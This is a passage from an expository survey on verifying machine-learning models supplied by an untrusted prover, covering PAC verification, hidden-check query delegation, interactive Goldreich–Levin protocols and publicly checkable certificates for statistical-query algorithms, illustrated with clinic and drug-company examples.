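Mutreja and Shafer also showed that the class of unions of d intervals reaches √d with α = 1. When d is 2, one rule in this class is "predict a return if the reading is between 2 and 3 or between 5 and 7". Multi-threshold rules are a special case, since each one predicts a return on one interval per department.

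The company divides the readings into d/ε pieces, each containing an ε/d fraction of the patients, and sends the clinic a table with the share of returning and non-returning patients in each. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, so it cuts through at most 2d pieces, which together contain at most a 2ε fraction of the patients. On every other piece, the rule makes the same prediction for everyone, and the table alone determines its loss there. The clinic can therefore work out the loss of every rule in the class to within about 2ε, and find the best one itself.

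Before relying on the table, the clinic checks it with an identity test. The table has 2d/ε entries, so the test needs about √(d/ε)/ε² = √d/ε^2.5 records. Mutreja and Shafer's sample bound has the same form, with an additional factor of log(1/δ). The number of records the honest company needs grows as d² instead of d³.

The factor of two disappears because the clinic no longer relies on a certificate that counts one kind of error. In the alternating population of ten readings, a table of outcomes would let the clinic compute the best loss of 40% directly. However, the company has to describe the population much more fully, and the approach only works if a short table determines the loss of every rule. Intervals on a line have that property, but it is unclear whether a neural network with hundreds of inputs does.

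### A class for which verification barely helps

The number of records a verifier needs lies between √d and d and depends on more than the class's VC dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes of VC dimension at most on the order of d·log d for which the verifier needs at least on the order of d records, so a prover reduces the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

The construction starts with 2d² patient profiles and a random collection of rules, each of which predicts a return for exactly half of the profiles. With high probability, no two rules both predict a return for more than three eighths of the profiles. If every patient returns, and their profiles are spread evenly over the half for which one rule f predicts a return, then f has zero loss. Every other rule in the collection wrongly predicts no return for at least an eighth of all profiles, which is a quarter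 of that half, so its loss is at least 25%.

A dishonest company can pretend that patients are spread evenly over all the profiles. If that were true, every rule in the class would have a loss of exactly 1/2, so an honest company could get some rule accepted. The clinic could expose the lie by noticing that profiles repeat too often, or that they all come from the half that f picks out. But repeats are unlikely until the clinic has on the order of d records, the square root of the number of profiles, and until then many rules in the class are consistent with everything it has seen. Its records look almost the same in the honest and dishonest cases, so it accepts a rule that has nothing to do with f.

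This lower bound applies only to proper verification, in which the verifier must output a rule from the class. A clinic that could use any rule would predict that everyone comes back. More generally, if a fixed function determines the outcomes, the company can send that function for the clinic to test on fresh records. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how many records improper verification requires when the outcomes are noisy.

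### Testing against a limited set of rules

The protocols above all ask the clinic to check a description of the population, and they differ in how detailed the description is. Bun and colleagues call the distance they use in place of total variation the fooling distance. For a set F of yes-or-no rules, they define it between distributions P and Q as

dist_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)| over all f in F.

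Two distributions are close if no rule in F outputs yes much more often under one than under the other. If F contains every possible rule, the largest such difference is the total variation distance.

Their example is a group of patients with a certain disease. The patients' features might be distributed as in the general population, or a subgroup that a small decision tree can pick out might be over-represented. With n yes-or-no features, the ordinary test of whether all combinations are equally common takes about 2^(n/2) records. Checking that no rule in F can find an over-represented subgroup takes about d/ε² records, where d is the VC dimension of F, however many combinations there are.

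To apply this to learning, Bun and colleagues replace each rule f with a rule on labelled examples that outputs yes when f mislabels the example. The probability of a yes is then the loss of f, and the fooling distance between two populations is the largest amount by which the loss of any rule in the class differs between them.

Bun and colleagues describe identity testing in this distance and PAC verification as mildly equivalent. In one direction, their general protocol turns a tester that can check any described distribution against the class into a verifier that works for every distribution and uses about as many records as the tester. With an existing tester for unions of k intervals, the verifier needs on the order of √k/ε² records, which removes the extra √(1/ε) factor from Mutreja and Shafer's protocol and matches their lower bound. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, ignoring constants,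 the verifier needs about 250,000 records, compared with 1.8 million for the earlier protocol and 25 million for learning.

The other direction, from verification to testing, is more limited. The tester runs a testable verification protocol and plays the honest company itself, much as in the √d lower bound. The resulting tester can check only whether a population has the expected inputs and fair-coin outcomes, not whether it matches an arbitrary description, which is why the equivalence is mild. The equivalence also concerns only the number of records the verifier needs, not the honest company's work, though Bun and colleagues suspect that efficient versions exist for their specific protocols.

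### A lower bound that depends on the population

The √d/ε² bound applies to verifiers that must work for every population, and its hard case spreads patients evenly over d profiles. A clinic's actual patient population may be much simpler. Suppose the hospital group has 10,000 departments but its patients attend only ten of them. The class still has VC dimension 10,000, but only ten thresholds affect the loss.

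Rademacher complexity takes this into account. To define it, we draw m patients from the population, toss a fair coin for each, and find the rule in the class that agrees or disagrees with the coins most consistently. If the best rule matches 60% of the tosses and misses 40%, we record the difference, 0.2. The Rademacher complexity R_m is the average of this number over all draws and tosses. It is close to 1 if the class can fit any pattern of noise on m patients, and it falls towards zero as m grows and the class can no longer fit the noise. This fall takes far more records when patients are spread over all 10,000 departments than when they come from only ten.

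Bun and colleagues prove that if R_m is greater than 4ε, for some m at least on the order of 1/ε⁴, then testable verification takes at least on the order of √m records. Suppose we draw m labelled patients from the expected population, with fair-coin outcomes, and split them at random into two groups. A class that can fit noise contains a rule whose loss differs between the groups by more than 2ε, so at least one group is more than ε away from the expected population in fooling distance. But if a clinic samples from that group, its data look like a sample from the expected population until some patient turns up twice, which takes about √m draws.

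When R_m behaves like √(d/m), as it does for many classes, this bound is about √d/ε. It is weaker than Mutreja and Shafer's bound by a factor of 1/ε, but it applies to the particular population the clinic expects. It doesn't cover distribution-specific verification, because the split groups violate the assumption about the inputs.

For testing itself, about m + 1/ε² records are enough to test a population against the class if R_m is at most ε/16. This leaves a quadratic gap between the lower and upper bounds, from √m to m, and no formula based on Rademacher complexity alone could close it. Unions of intervals are near the bottom of the range, and the classes that Goldwasser and colleagues built to resist verification give testing problems near the top.

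### Rectangles

A rectangle extends an interval to two readings, as in "blood pressure between 140 and 160 and age between 60 and 75". Bun and colleagues combine their general construction with a recent tester for unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions to obtain a verification protocol for such sets. For a fixed n, the verifier needs about k^(6/7)·(log k)ⁿ records, multiplied by a large power of 1/ε that depends on n, whereas learning needs a number of records proportional to k.

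The protocol saves a factor of only k^(1/7) in k. For ten million rectangles this is a factor of ten, and the logarithmic term more than cancels it. With two readings, k^(1/7) overtakes (log k)² only when k reaches roughly 10²⁴, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε. The protocol shows that verification can take less data than learning beyond one dimension, for every population and with α = 1, but it would not reduce the number of records any real clinic needs.

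## Letting an untrusted prover answer the verifier's queries

In the protocols above, the clinic needs fewer records than the company, but both use the same kind of records. A verifier can also use a kind of data that is easier to get than the prover's. The drug company mentioned earlier, for example, can make membership queries by testing any compound it chooses, while its customer has only random examples. Some rules are easy to find with membership queries but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to find from random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the customer can still verify such rules if the company makes the queries and the customer secretly checks some of the answers.

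### Hidden checks

The simplest version of this idea, query delegation, is for a customer who has few labelled examples but many unlabelled ones. The customer takes k compounds it has already tested, shuffles them into a long list of untested compounds from the same population, and asks the company to label the whole list. If the company gets any of the k tested compounds wrong, the customer rejects. Otherwise, the customer runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the company's labels.

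The company cannot tell which compounds the customer has tested, so it cannot choose its lies to avoid them. If it lies about 5% of the list, the probability that 100 hidden checks all miss the lies is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it lies about only 0.5%, the probability rises to 0.995^100, or about 61%, but these lies do little harm. Each false label changes the number of mistakes any rule makes on the list by at most one, so lies about 0.5% of the list shift each rule's measured loss by at most half a percentage point.

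Goldwasser and colleagues set k = 4·ln(2/δ)/ε, so that a company that lies about more than a fraction ε/4 of the list goes undetected with probability at most δ/2. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the customer needs 738 tested compounds, whatever the VC dimension of the class. With a VC dimension of 10,000, the company would have to label on the order of 400 million compounds.

The √d lower bound does not apply here, because its hard case has random outcomes, whereas query delegation requires a fixed function to determine every label. The customer also needs this condition in practice, because if 2% of the customer's own test results were wrong, an honest company would match all 738 of them less than once in a million attempts.

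Query delegation saves labels but not computation, since the customer still has to run a learning algorithm that works from random examples, and for some classes nobody knows an efficient one.

### Rules as sums of parities

An important example is the class of Fourier-sparse functions. Suppose a compound is toxic if it contains at least two of three chemical groups. A parity is a rule, defined by a subset of the groups, that predicts "toxic" if a compound contains an odd number of the groups in that subset. Three groups have eight subsets, so there are eight parities. The Fourier coefficient of a parity is the share of all possible compounds on which it agrees with the true rule, minus the share on which it disagrees.

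| Parity over | Agrees with the true rule on | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | 4 of 8 compounds | 0 |
| Any one group (3 parities) | 6 of 8 | 1/2 |
| Any two groups (3 parities) | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| All three groups | 2 of 8 | −1/2 |

If we write −1 for "toxic" and +1 for "safe", every rule equals the sum of the parities, each multiplied by its coefficient. For a compound that contains only groups 1 and 2, the three single-group parities are −1, −1 and +1, and the parity over all three groups is +1. The sum is ½(−1 − 1 + 1) − ½(1) = −1, so the rule labels the compound toxic.

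A function is t-sparse if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero. Someone who knows which parities have large coefficients can learn such a function from random examples, because each coefficient is an average. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 random examples are enough to estimate one coefficient to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The right parities are hard to find. With 100 groups there are 2^100 parities, or about 10^30. About 60,000 examples would be enough to estimate all their coefficients at once, but nobody could carry out 10^30 calculations. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1 (Parseval's identity), so at most 100 coefficients can have a size of 0.1 or more. A parity with a coefficient of 0.1 agrees with the true rule on 55% of compounds, so finding it from random examples means learning parity with noise when 45% of the labels are wrong, which cryptographers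 assume to be hard.

Membership queries make it easy. Adding one group to a compound changes the parity's prediction exactly when the group belongs to the parity's subset, so a chemist can learn about the subset by testing compounds that differ in a single group. A random batch almost never contains such a pair. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, uses queries of this kind to find every parity with a large coefficient. (It can also serve to clean a model that may contain a planted flaw.)

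### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

In the interactive version, the customer runs the algorithm and the company answers its queries. The customer can't directly tell if the company leaves a parity with a large coefficient off a list, so the protocol has to make such omissions detectable. With 100 groups and a threshold of τ = 0.1 for a large coefficient, one round works as follows.

1. The customer takes 26 compounds that it has tested and secretly picks one group at random. It flips that group in each compound, adding it if absent and removing it if present.
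2. It considers every compound it can get by combining the 26 flipped ones, where a group that occurs an even number of times cancels out. This gives 2^26, or about 67 million, base points. It sends the company a random set of 26 base points that generates the same collection.
3. For every base point and every one of the 100 groups, the company flips that group and reports whether the resulting compound is toxic. This takes 6.7 billion labels.
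4. The customer finds its 26 tested compounds among the answers and rejects if any label is wrong.

The tested compounds are always on the list, because flipping the secret group a second time turns the 26 flipped compounds back into the originals. The company does not know which group the customer picked. It also cannot tell which base points came from tested compounds, because those compounds and their flipped versions were both uniformly random.

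If the labels pass, the customer looks for each parity with a large coefficient. It guesses the parity's value at the 26 base points it sent, and tries all 2^26 possible guesses. A correct guess fixes the parity's value at every other base point, because the parity of a combination follows from the parities of its parts. For each group, every base point now provides a vote. The customer compares the parity's value at the base point with the company's label for the same compound with the group flipped. If they differ, the vote is that the group belongs to the parity's subset. The vote is right whenever the true rule agrees with the parity at the flipped compound, which happens about 55% of the time, so the majority of 67 million votes is almost certainly right. Doing this for all 100 groups reveals the subset. (The customer also keeps the complementary subset, to catch parities that usually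 disagree with the rule.)

Wrong guesses add useless parities to the customer's list, but these do no harm because the customer estimates the coefficient of every listed parity from its own random examples. It then outputs the sum of the listed parities, weighted by these estimates. The sum may contain many more than t parities. Its values need not be −1 or +1, so Goldwasser and colleagues measure its loss by squared error. They prove that this loss is within ε of the best that any t-sparse function achieves, even if the true rule is not sparse.

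### The odds of catching a lie

With true labels, the correct answer gets about 55% of the votes, so it keeps its majority even if the company lies about 2.5% of the labels for each group. To hide a parity, the company must lie about more than 2.5% of the labels for at least one group. The customer's secret group is that one with probability 1/100, and if it is, the lies include a tested compound with probability at least 2.5%. The customer therefore catches the company with probability at least 1/4,000 per round. This bound is conservative, because the proof counts only one of the customer's 26 tested compounds.

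For 95% confidence, the protocol uses about 17,300 rounds. If the company lies too much in nearly all of them, it escapes detection with probability about 1.3%. Otherwise it is honest enough in at least five rounds, each of which finds all the large coefficients with probability at least 1/2. The customer combines the lists from every round, so it misses a large coefficient only if all of those rounds fail, which happens with probability at most about 3%. The parties can run all the rounds at once and exchange only two messages.

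The customer uses about 450,000 labelled compounds for these rounds, while the company has to supply about 10^14 labels. No laboratory could produce that many, but a company that answers queries by running a program might. The theorem bounds how the work grows, which is polynomially in the number of groups instead of doubling with each new one.

### A verifier whose data does not grow with the input

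The customer in this protocol needs more labelled examples as the number n of groups rises. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, removed this dependence. Their verifier finds the t parities with the largest coefficients, up to an error ε, from a number of random examples polynomial in t/ε.

Without a prover, a learner needs at least about n labels to identify a parity, because there are 2^n possible parities and each label provides at most one bit of information. In Gur and colleagues' protocol, the prover names the parities, and the verifier only checks that the prover has not left out one with a larger Fourier coefficient.

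To do this, the verifier picks s random compounds and sorts all parities into buckets according to their values on those compounds. Two different parities take the same value on a random compound half the time, so they share a bucket with probability 2^(−s). With s = 18, there are about 262,000 buckets, and the chance that at least two of 100 large parities share a bucket is about 2%.

The verifier estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in each bucket, since it cannot go through the parities one by one. This sum equals the average of a signed product of four labels. Three of the labels are taken at random compounds and the fourth at a compound that combines those three with some of the s compounds, and the sign depends on the bucket. Suppose a bucket contains one coefficient of 0.5 and all the others are at most 0.1. The squares of the others could add up to 0.75, which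 would make the large coefficient hard to detect from a sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to at most 0.0075. The fourth root of the total then lies between 0.5 and about 0.514, so the verifier learns the size of the largest coefficient almost exactly. It rejects if some bucket contains none of the prover's parities but has a coefficient clearly larger than the smallest one on the prover's list.

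The fourth label still requires a membership query, and the verifier has only random examples. Gur and colleagues give a general way to replace such queries with random examples and the prover's answers. Suppose the verifier would ask q queries. It puts a labelled random example in a randomly chosen position, generates the other q − 1 queries to fit around it, and sends the whole set to the prover. The verifier can check only the answer whose label it already knows, so a prover that lies about one answer in a set escapes detection with probability 1 − 1/q. With q = 1,000, a single lie goes unnoticed 99.9% of the time, but one lie in each of 3,000 sets goes entirely unnoticed only about 5% of the time. The verifier sends 200·q·ln(1/δ) sets, about 600,000 for δ = 0.05, and accepts the majority result. To get a false list accepted, the prover would have to corrupt nearly half of the sets.

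The conversion requires each query, taken alone, to have the same distribution as the random examples. The verifier must also choose all its queries before it sees any answers. Gur and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers.

### Other classes of functions

Some tolerant testers, which estimate the best loss in a class, need few labels if they can make membership queries. Gur and colleagues combine such a tester with query delegation to verify k-juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of the n inputs, such as a toxicity rule that involves five groups out of a thousand. The verifier needs 2^k·poly(k/ε) examples regardless of n, while the honest prover needs on the order of k·2^k·log(n)/ε². The verifier therefore needs less data by only a factor of log n, and at realistic sizes the polynomial could cancel that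 reduction.

They also verify AC⁰[2], the class of functions that small circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute from AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. They adapt a membership-query learner that guarantees a loss only within some factor of the best possible, on the order of (log n)^(16d+8) for circuits of depth d. For two layers and a thousand inputs, this factor is about 10^40. The theorem also requires the best loss to be above about 10^(−15), so at that size it guarantees nothing. The result is of theoretical interest because a verifier with random examples can manage with a prover's help, whereas a version of that learner without queries would give much faster algorithms for learning parity with noise.

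If the honest prover has unlimited computing power, Gur and colleagues can verify any class, for any population of inputs, from on the order of 1/ε labelled examples. The prover searches the class for the rule with the fewest mistakes, then uses the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to prove that it searched correctly. Because unlimited computing power makes the problem trivial, Gur and colleagues insist on efficient provers. As in simple query delegation, a fixed function must determine the labels.

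### Later work on delegated queries

In *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (2023), the prover has a quantum computer and quantum data, and the verifier has an ordinary computer and random examples. The verifier knows in advance the approximate sum of the squares of all the coefficients, and it uses this instead of hidden checks to detect omissions from the prover's list. It estimates the coefficients on the list and rejects if the sum of their squares is too small.

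This method can handle noisy labels, which reduce the total below 1, but the client must know the total very precisely. If the client knows only that the total lies between a² and b², the theorem applies only for ε of at least 4k·√(b² − a²), where k is the number of parities. For k = 5 and ε = 0.1, that range can be at most 0.000025 wide. The protocol guarantees only α = 2, and it assumes that no non-zero coefficient is too small.

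*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses delegation to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The verifier could do any of the required computations itself, but they are demanding, so it hands most of them to the prover and repeats a random few. This reduces its workload from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε², or from a million to ten thousand at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. As in simple query delegation, the final estimate tolerates a small number of undetected errors. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* applies the same principle to evaluation scores.

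Hidden checks protect estimates of averages, so they give little protection against lies about rare inputs. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a verifier chooses between two models with the help of two competing provers. The paper describes a case in which a verifier with only random labelled examples cannot refute the dishonest prover until it draws one particular input. If that input occurs once in a million examples, the verifier needs about a million examples. With membership queries, the verifier could ask for the label as soon as the honest prover pointed to the input.

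Hidden checks also depend on secrecy. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* assumes that a cheating prover knows the exact answer to every query the verifier makes, so the verifier has no secret answers to check against.

### When the inputs are not uniform

The Goldreich–Levin protocols of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Gur and colleagues both assume that every combination of groups is equally common. Experimenters can arrange this by choosing the inputs at random, as in a trial that switches each of thirty factors on or off by coin toss. In a real catalogue of compounds, some combinations are much more common than others.

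If the inputs are not uniform, the prover may be able to recognise the hidden checks. Suppose each of the 100 groups occurs independently in 5% of compounds, so that a real compound contains about five groups. A typical base point combines about 13 compounds and contains about 37 groups. The company can answer truthfully about every compound with fewer than 20 groups and lie about the rest, which make up more than 99% of the list. The customer will almost never notice.

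The customer's own estimates also go wrong. In the example with three groups, suppose half the compounds contain all three groups and the other half contain none. The parity over each single group and the parity over all three then always agree with the true rule, so the customer estimates all four coefficients as 1. Its weighted sum is therefore 4 for a safe compound, when the correct value is 1.

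The customer cannot easily check whether its inputs are uniform, because the ordinary test takes on the order of 2^50 (about 10^15) examples for 100 groups. Testable learners, which give the same kind of guarantee as testable verification but without a prover, avoid this test by checking only for departures from uniformity that could cause errors. Bun and colleagues obtain such learners for decision trees and for halfspaces (rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold), but their learners make membership queries themselves. Letting a prover answer those queries would bring back the problem of hiding the checks, because a prover with unlimited computing power could still tell real compounds from artificial ones even if the inputs pass a test against a limited set of rules.

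Simple query delegation does not have this problem, because every compound on the list is a real one. It works for any population, as long as the tested and untested compounds both come from it. If the customer had tested only compounds that are cheap to buy, the company could guess which ones had been tested. However, simple delegation does not help with Fourier-sparse functions, because the customer would still need an efficient way to learn them from random examples.

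## Published certificates for adaptive data analysis

A protocol with hidden checks convinces one customer at a time. Each customer chooses its own secret checks, so the company has to be online to label a new list for each one. Customers cannot easily share the result, because an outsider who reads the messages cannot tell whether the checks were really secret or the two parties staged the exchange, and the customer's compounds may not resemble the outsider's. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Michael Ngo and Michael Kim add that a company that has spent heavily on training a model may refuse to go through such a protocol more than once, or at all.

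One proposal is for the company to publish a certificate along with the model. Anyone can check the certificate against their own data at any time, without contacting the company. The construction works for algorithms that learn only through averages. It saves data because checking a list of averages takes far fewer records than choosing each average based on the previous answers.

### Statistical queries

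In Kearns's statistical query model, an algorithm asks an oracle what share of a population meets a condition, for example, what share of patients had a reading below 5 and came back. The algorithm never sees individual examples. The oracle's answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. To learn in this model, an algorithm must succeed whatever errors the oracle makes within that tolerance.

Suppose that blood readings are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and that everyone with a reading of at least t* comes back and nobody else does. An algorithm can find a good threshold by repeated halving. It first queries the share of all patients who have a reading below 512 and came back. If the answer is above τ, such patients must exist, so t* is below 512 and the algorithm next tries 256. If the answer is at most τ, it tries 768. After ten queries, two neighbouring numbers remain, and the algorithm outputs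 the lower one. This threshold is never below t*. The patients it gets wrong make up at most 2τ of the population, because the oracle's answer for their share was at most τ and its error is at most τ. With τ = 0.01, the rule has a loss of at most 2%.

Most standard learning algorithms fit this model. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the weights at each step using averages over the data. The main exception is learning parities, so the Fourier-sparse functions of the previous section need other methods.

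### The cost of choosing queries one at a time

If an analyst fixes all k queries before looking at any data, one sample can answer them all. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that any one average is off by more than τ, and multiplying this bound by k bounds the probability that at least one of them is. A sample of size ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²), which grows only with the logarithm of k, is therefore enough to keep every error within τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

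This calculation fails if the analyst chooses queries based on earlier answers. Suppose each patient's outcome is a fair coin toss, and a clinic has 10,000 records, each containing 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether each digit of a long serial number is even. For each fact, the analyst asks how often it matches the outcome. The true figure is always 50%, but on the clinic's records some facts match slightly more often and some slightly less. The analyst then builds a rule that predicts the outcome by majority vote, counting each fact in the direction it leaned. Each vote is right on about 50.4% of the clinic's records. The majority is right on about 79% of them, but on only half of new patients. If the analyst had fixed all 10,001 queries in advance, the sample's answers would probably all have been within 2.5 percentage points of the true values.

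Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that plain sample averages are guaranteed to be accurate for adaptive queries only when the sample has at least about k/τ² records. Methods that need fewer records began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). They rely on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the answers, usually by adding random noise. An analyst who sees only private answers cannot easily arrive at queries that fit the particular sample, as Dagan and Kur (2020) explain in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*.

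A rough calculation gives the number of records needed. Changing one of n records moves an average by at most 1/n. If each answer has noise of about τ, it reveals about 1/(nτ) about any one record. Over k answers, these amounts add up like random errors, to about √k/(nτ). A theorem in Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states that private answers accurate on the sample are also accurate on the population if this total is at most a small constant times τ. That requires n to be about √k/τ².

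The table compares the three costs for a million queries and τ = 0.01, ignoring constants and, in the middle row, logarithmic factors.

| Task | Records needed | For k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer adaptive queries with plain averages | k/τ² | 10 billion |
| Answer adaptive queries with the best known methods | √k/τ² | 10 million |
| Answer a list fixed in advance | ln(k)/τ² | 140,000 |

Some algorithms make many queries at once and need only a few rounds. An analyst can use a fresh sample for each round, which takes about r·ln(k)/τ² records for r rounds. For a million queries, this takes fewer records than adding noise if there are fewer than about 70 rounds.

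Steinke and Ullman proved that the number of records any method needs must grow at least as fast as √k when each record can hold enough information. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), the same holds for efficient methods with smaller records. So the number of records a learner needs grows exponentially faster with k than the number needed to check a fixed list. But Steinke and Ullman's bound does not include the factor 1/τ². For a million queries it gives about a thousand records, so it does not prove that the ten million in the table are necessary. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) gives improved lower bounds for the problem.

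### How the certificate works

The company must choose its queries adaptively, but once it has finished, the queries form a fixed list. Ngo and Kim use this fact to build a certificate for any deterministic statistical query algorithm, meaning one that makes no random choices of its own.

1. The company runs the algorithm on its own data, answers every query to within τ/3, and records the answers.
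2. It publishes the resulting model h and the list of answers.
3. The clinic runs the same algorithm. Whenever the algorithm asks a query, the clinic gives it the next published answer. The clinic rejects if the algorithm does not end by outputting h.
4. The replay has now given the clinic the full list of queries. It estimates all the answers from its own records, each to within τ/3, and rejects if any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3.

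The check can err only if a sample is unlucky. If the company is honest and its data come from the same population as the clinic's, each published answer and the clinic's estimate are within τ/3 of the truth, so they differ by at most 2τ/3 and the clinic accepts. If a dishonest company's certificate passes, every published answer is within 2τ/3 + τ/3 = τ of the truth. The replay was therefore a valid run of the algorithm with tolerance τ, and every valid run outputs a good model.

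In the halving example, the certificate consists of ten numbers. If the company publishes a threshold other than the one its answers lead to, the replay exposes it. Suppose instead that the company reports 5% for a share that is really zero, to push the threshold down. The replay then goes through, but the clinic's own estimate is at most 0.33%, so it rejects. (In this example the clinic could simply test the rule on fresh records, because a perfect rule exists. The certificate works in the same way for algorithms with other goals.)

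For a million queries with τ = 0.01, the company needs about ten million records and the clinic about 140,000, ignoring constants. Each answer takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, so the certificate is about 830 kilobytes. If we include the constants in Hoeffding's inequality and the stricter tolerance of τ/3, the clinic needs about 790,000 records for 95% confidence. The company's number also rises to several hundred million.

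As with any held-out test, the company must not have seen the clinic's test records when it writes the certificate. If the clinic rejects a certificate and tells the company how far off each answer was, the company can fit a second certificate to those records, so the clinic should test the second one on new records.

The clinic has to rely on a theorem about the algorithm, because this certificate, unlike a certificate of loss, contains no lower bound on the best loss in the class. If someone has proved that the algorithm always finds an ε-good hypothesis when the answers to its queries are accurate to within τ, then h is ε-good for the clinic's population. Nobody has such a theorem for training large neural networks, so for those a certificate would show only that the training algorithm outputs h when it receives answers that are accurate for the clinic's patients. This is still more than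 a cryptographic proof of training provides. The company that trained on records from a specialist heart hospital could prove that it had carried out every step correctly, but its published averages would fail the test on an ordinary clinic's records.

### Verification relative to an algorithm

In 2023, Mutreja and Shafer had already proposed comparing a model with what a particular algorithm would achieve, since many algorithms used in practice come with no guarantee about the best loss in a class. Under their definition, the verifier either rejects or ends with an output whose loss is at most ε above the expected loss of the algorithm's output. They use the expected loss because the verifier does not have the records the algorithm would use on any one run, so it cannot know how well that run would have gone.

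In one example, a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every road has a camera on at least one end. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but a simple greedy algorithm never uses more than twice as many cameras as necessary, and on some road networks its choice is the best possible. A verified plan must use nearly as few cameras as the greedy algorithm would on this city's roads, though it may miss a small fraction of the roads. If there are n junctions with a bounded number of roads each, finding such a plan takes on the order of n randomly sampled roads, while checking one takes about √n.

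In the interactive protocol for statistical query algorithms, the verifier runs the algorithm and sends each batch of queries to the prover. The queries in a batch divide the population into s groups, where members of the same group give the same answers to every query in the batch. The prover sends the share of the population in each group, and the verifier checks these shares with an identity test, which needs on the order of √s·log(b)/τ² records for b batches.

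This can take less data than checking the answers one by one. Suppose an algorithm asks 100 million batches of queries, each containing a query for every possible combination of 10,000 groups. With τ = 0.01 and constants ignored, checking every answer takes about 70 million records, and the identity tests about 18 million. For arbitrary adaptive queries, the 2026 journal version by Mutreja and Shafer also includes the simpler check, in which the verifier waits until the algorithm has finished and tests all the answers at once. Ngo and Kim found the same check independently and showed how to remove the interaction.

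Comparing a model with an algorithm's expected loss is difficult because that loss depends on which oracle answers the algorithm's queries. Mutreja and Shafer describe an algorithm that makes a single query, for the share of patients who satisfy an impossible condition. The true answer is zero, but an oracle with tolerance 0.01 may reply 0.0037, and the digits 37 could be a code for the best model. With this oracle the algorithm performs perfectly, although it has learned nothing from the data. They therefore measure the algorithm's loss with the worst oracle that the tolerance allows. Ngo and Kim avoid the problem by requiring the algorithm to succeed with every valid oracle.

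### Users with different populations

A published certificate will reach clinics whose patients differ from the company's. Ngo and Kim call a certificate scheme universally sound if, for any user population, the user either rejects or ends up with a model that is good for that population. This follows from ordinary soundness, which holds against every possible prover, including an honest company whose data came from a different population. The clinic therefore doesn't need to know where the company's data came from.

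If a certificate passes, the two populations agree, to within the tolerance, on the averages that this run of the algorithm queried, but they may differ in other ways. In the halving example, the company's patients could all be over 60 and the clinic's all under 30, and the clinic could still accept the threshold, because none of the algorithm's queries involved age. The clinic can also check the same certificate next year on new records to see whether the model is still good for its patients, even if the company no longer exists.

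However, clinics may often reject honest certificates. Ngo and Kim guarantee acceptance only when the two populations are identical, and leave similar populations to future work. If the true answers to even one query differ by more than 4τ/3 between the populations, the clinic will reject the certificate unless its sample is unlucky. With τ = 0.01, a million averages must all agree to within about 1.3 percentage points. If one of the queries asks what share of patients are over 65, most clinics will probably reject. They learn nothing from this about whether the company was honest, and the model might still work well for them.

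A company could publish separate certificates for many populations and let each clinic look for one that passes. Testing a hundred certificates on the same sample would raise the number of records the clinic needs only from about 140,000 to 180,000, ignoring constants, but the clinic might have to replay the algorithm a hundred times.

### A private check

A clinic that announces its verdict may reveal something about its patients. Ngo and Kim show that it can make the verdict differentially private with little overhead. The clinic calculates how far each published answer is from its own estimate. It then picks a difference at random, strongly favouring the largest, and accepts if it is at most τ/2. If the company was honest, the differences are all clearly below τ/2. If some answer is off by more than τ, the largest difference is at least 15τ/16, and the clinic will almost certainly pick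 one close to it and reject.

Suppose the clinic wants no patient's record to change the probability of either verdict by more than a factor of about 2.7. With a million queries and τ = 0.01, this guarantee adds about 1,400 records to the 140,000, ignoring constants. Publishing answers to a million fixed queries with the same protection can take on the order of 100 million records. The private check needs far fewer because the clinic releases one verdict instead of a million numbers.

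This protects only the clinic's patients. An honest company can also make its published answers private with the same noise it adds to handle adaptive queries, but the certificate does not prove that it did so.

### Algorithms that toss coins

Many learning algorithms make random choices, such as a network's initial weights, and may fail for a small share of those choices. A company that chose its own random numbers could keep trying new ones until it got a bad model, and still publish a certificate with perfectly accurate answers.

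In an interactive protocol, the clinic can prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself. Ngo and Kim divide a randomised algorithm into epochs. The algorithm draws fresh random numbers at the start of each epoch and runs deterministically until the next. An algorithm that uses randomness only for its starting point has one epoch, while one that picks a random batch of examples at every step has one epoch per step. The clinic sends the random numbers at the start of each epoch, and the company replies with its answers for that epoch.

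The company now knows the random numbers when it answers, so the algorithm must succeed even if the oracle's errors depend on them. Some algorithms fail in that case. Suppose an algorithm adds up 10,000 answers, each with a random plus or minus sign and an error of 0.01. If the errors don't depend on the signs, they mostly cancel and total about 1. If they do, they can all push the same way and total 100. For such algorithms, the clinic can keep its random numbers secret, send the company one query at a time, and test all the answers at the end. This saves as much data, but both parties must be online.

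To publish a certificate, the company needs random numbers that it cannot choose and that everyone can check. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the company applies a hash function at each epoch to everything it has written so far and uses the output as its random numbers. Any reader can repeat the calculation. The company can still influence the result by making a harmless change to an earlier message and hashing again. If the algorithm fails for one set of random numbers in a million, the company can expect to find a bad set after about a million attempts.

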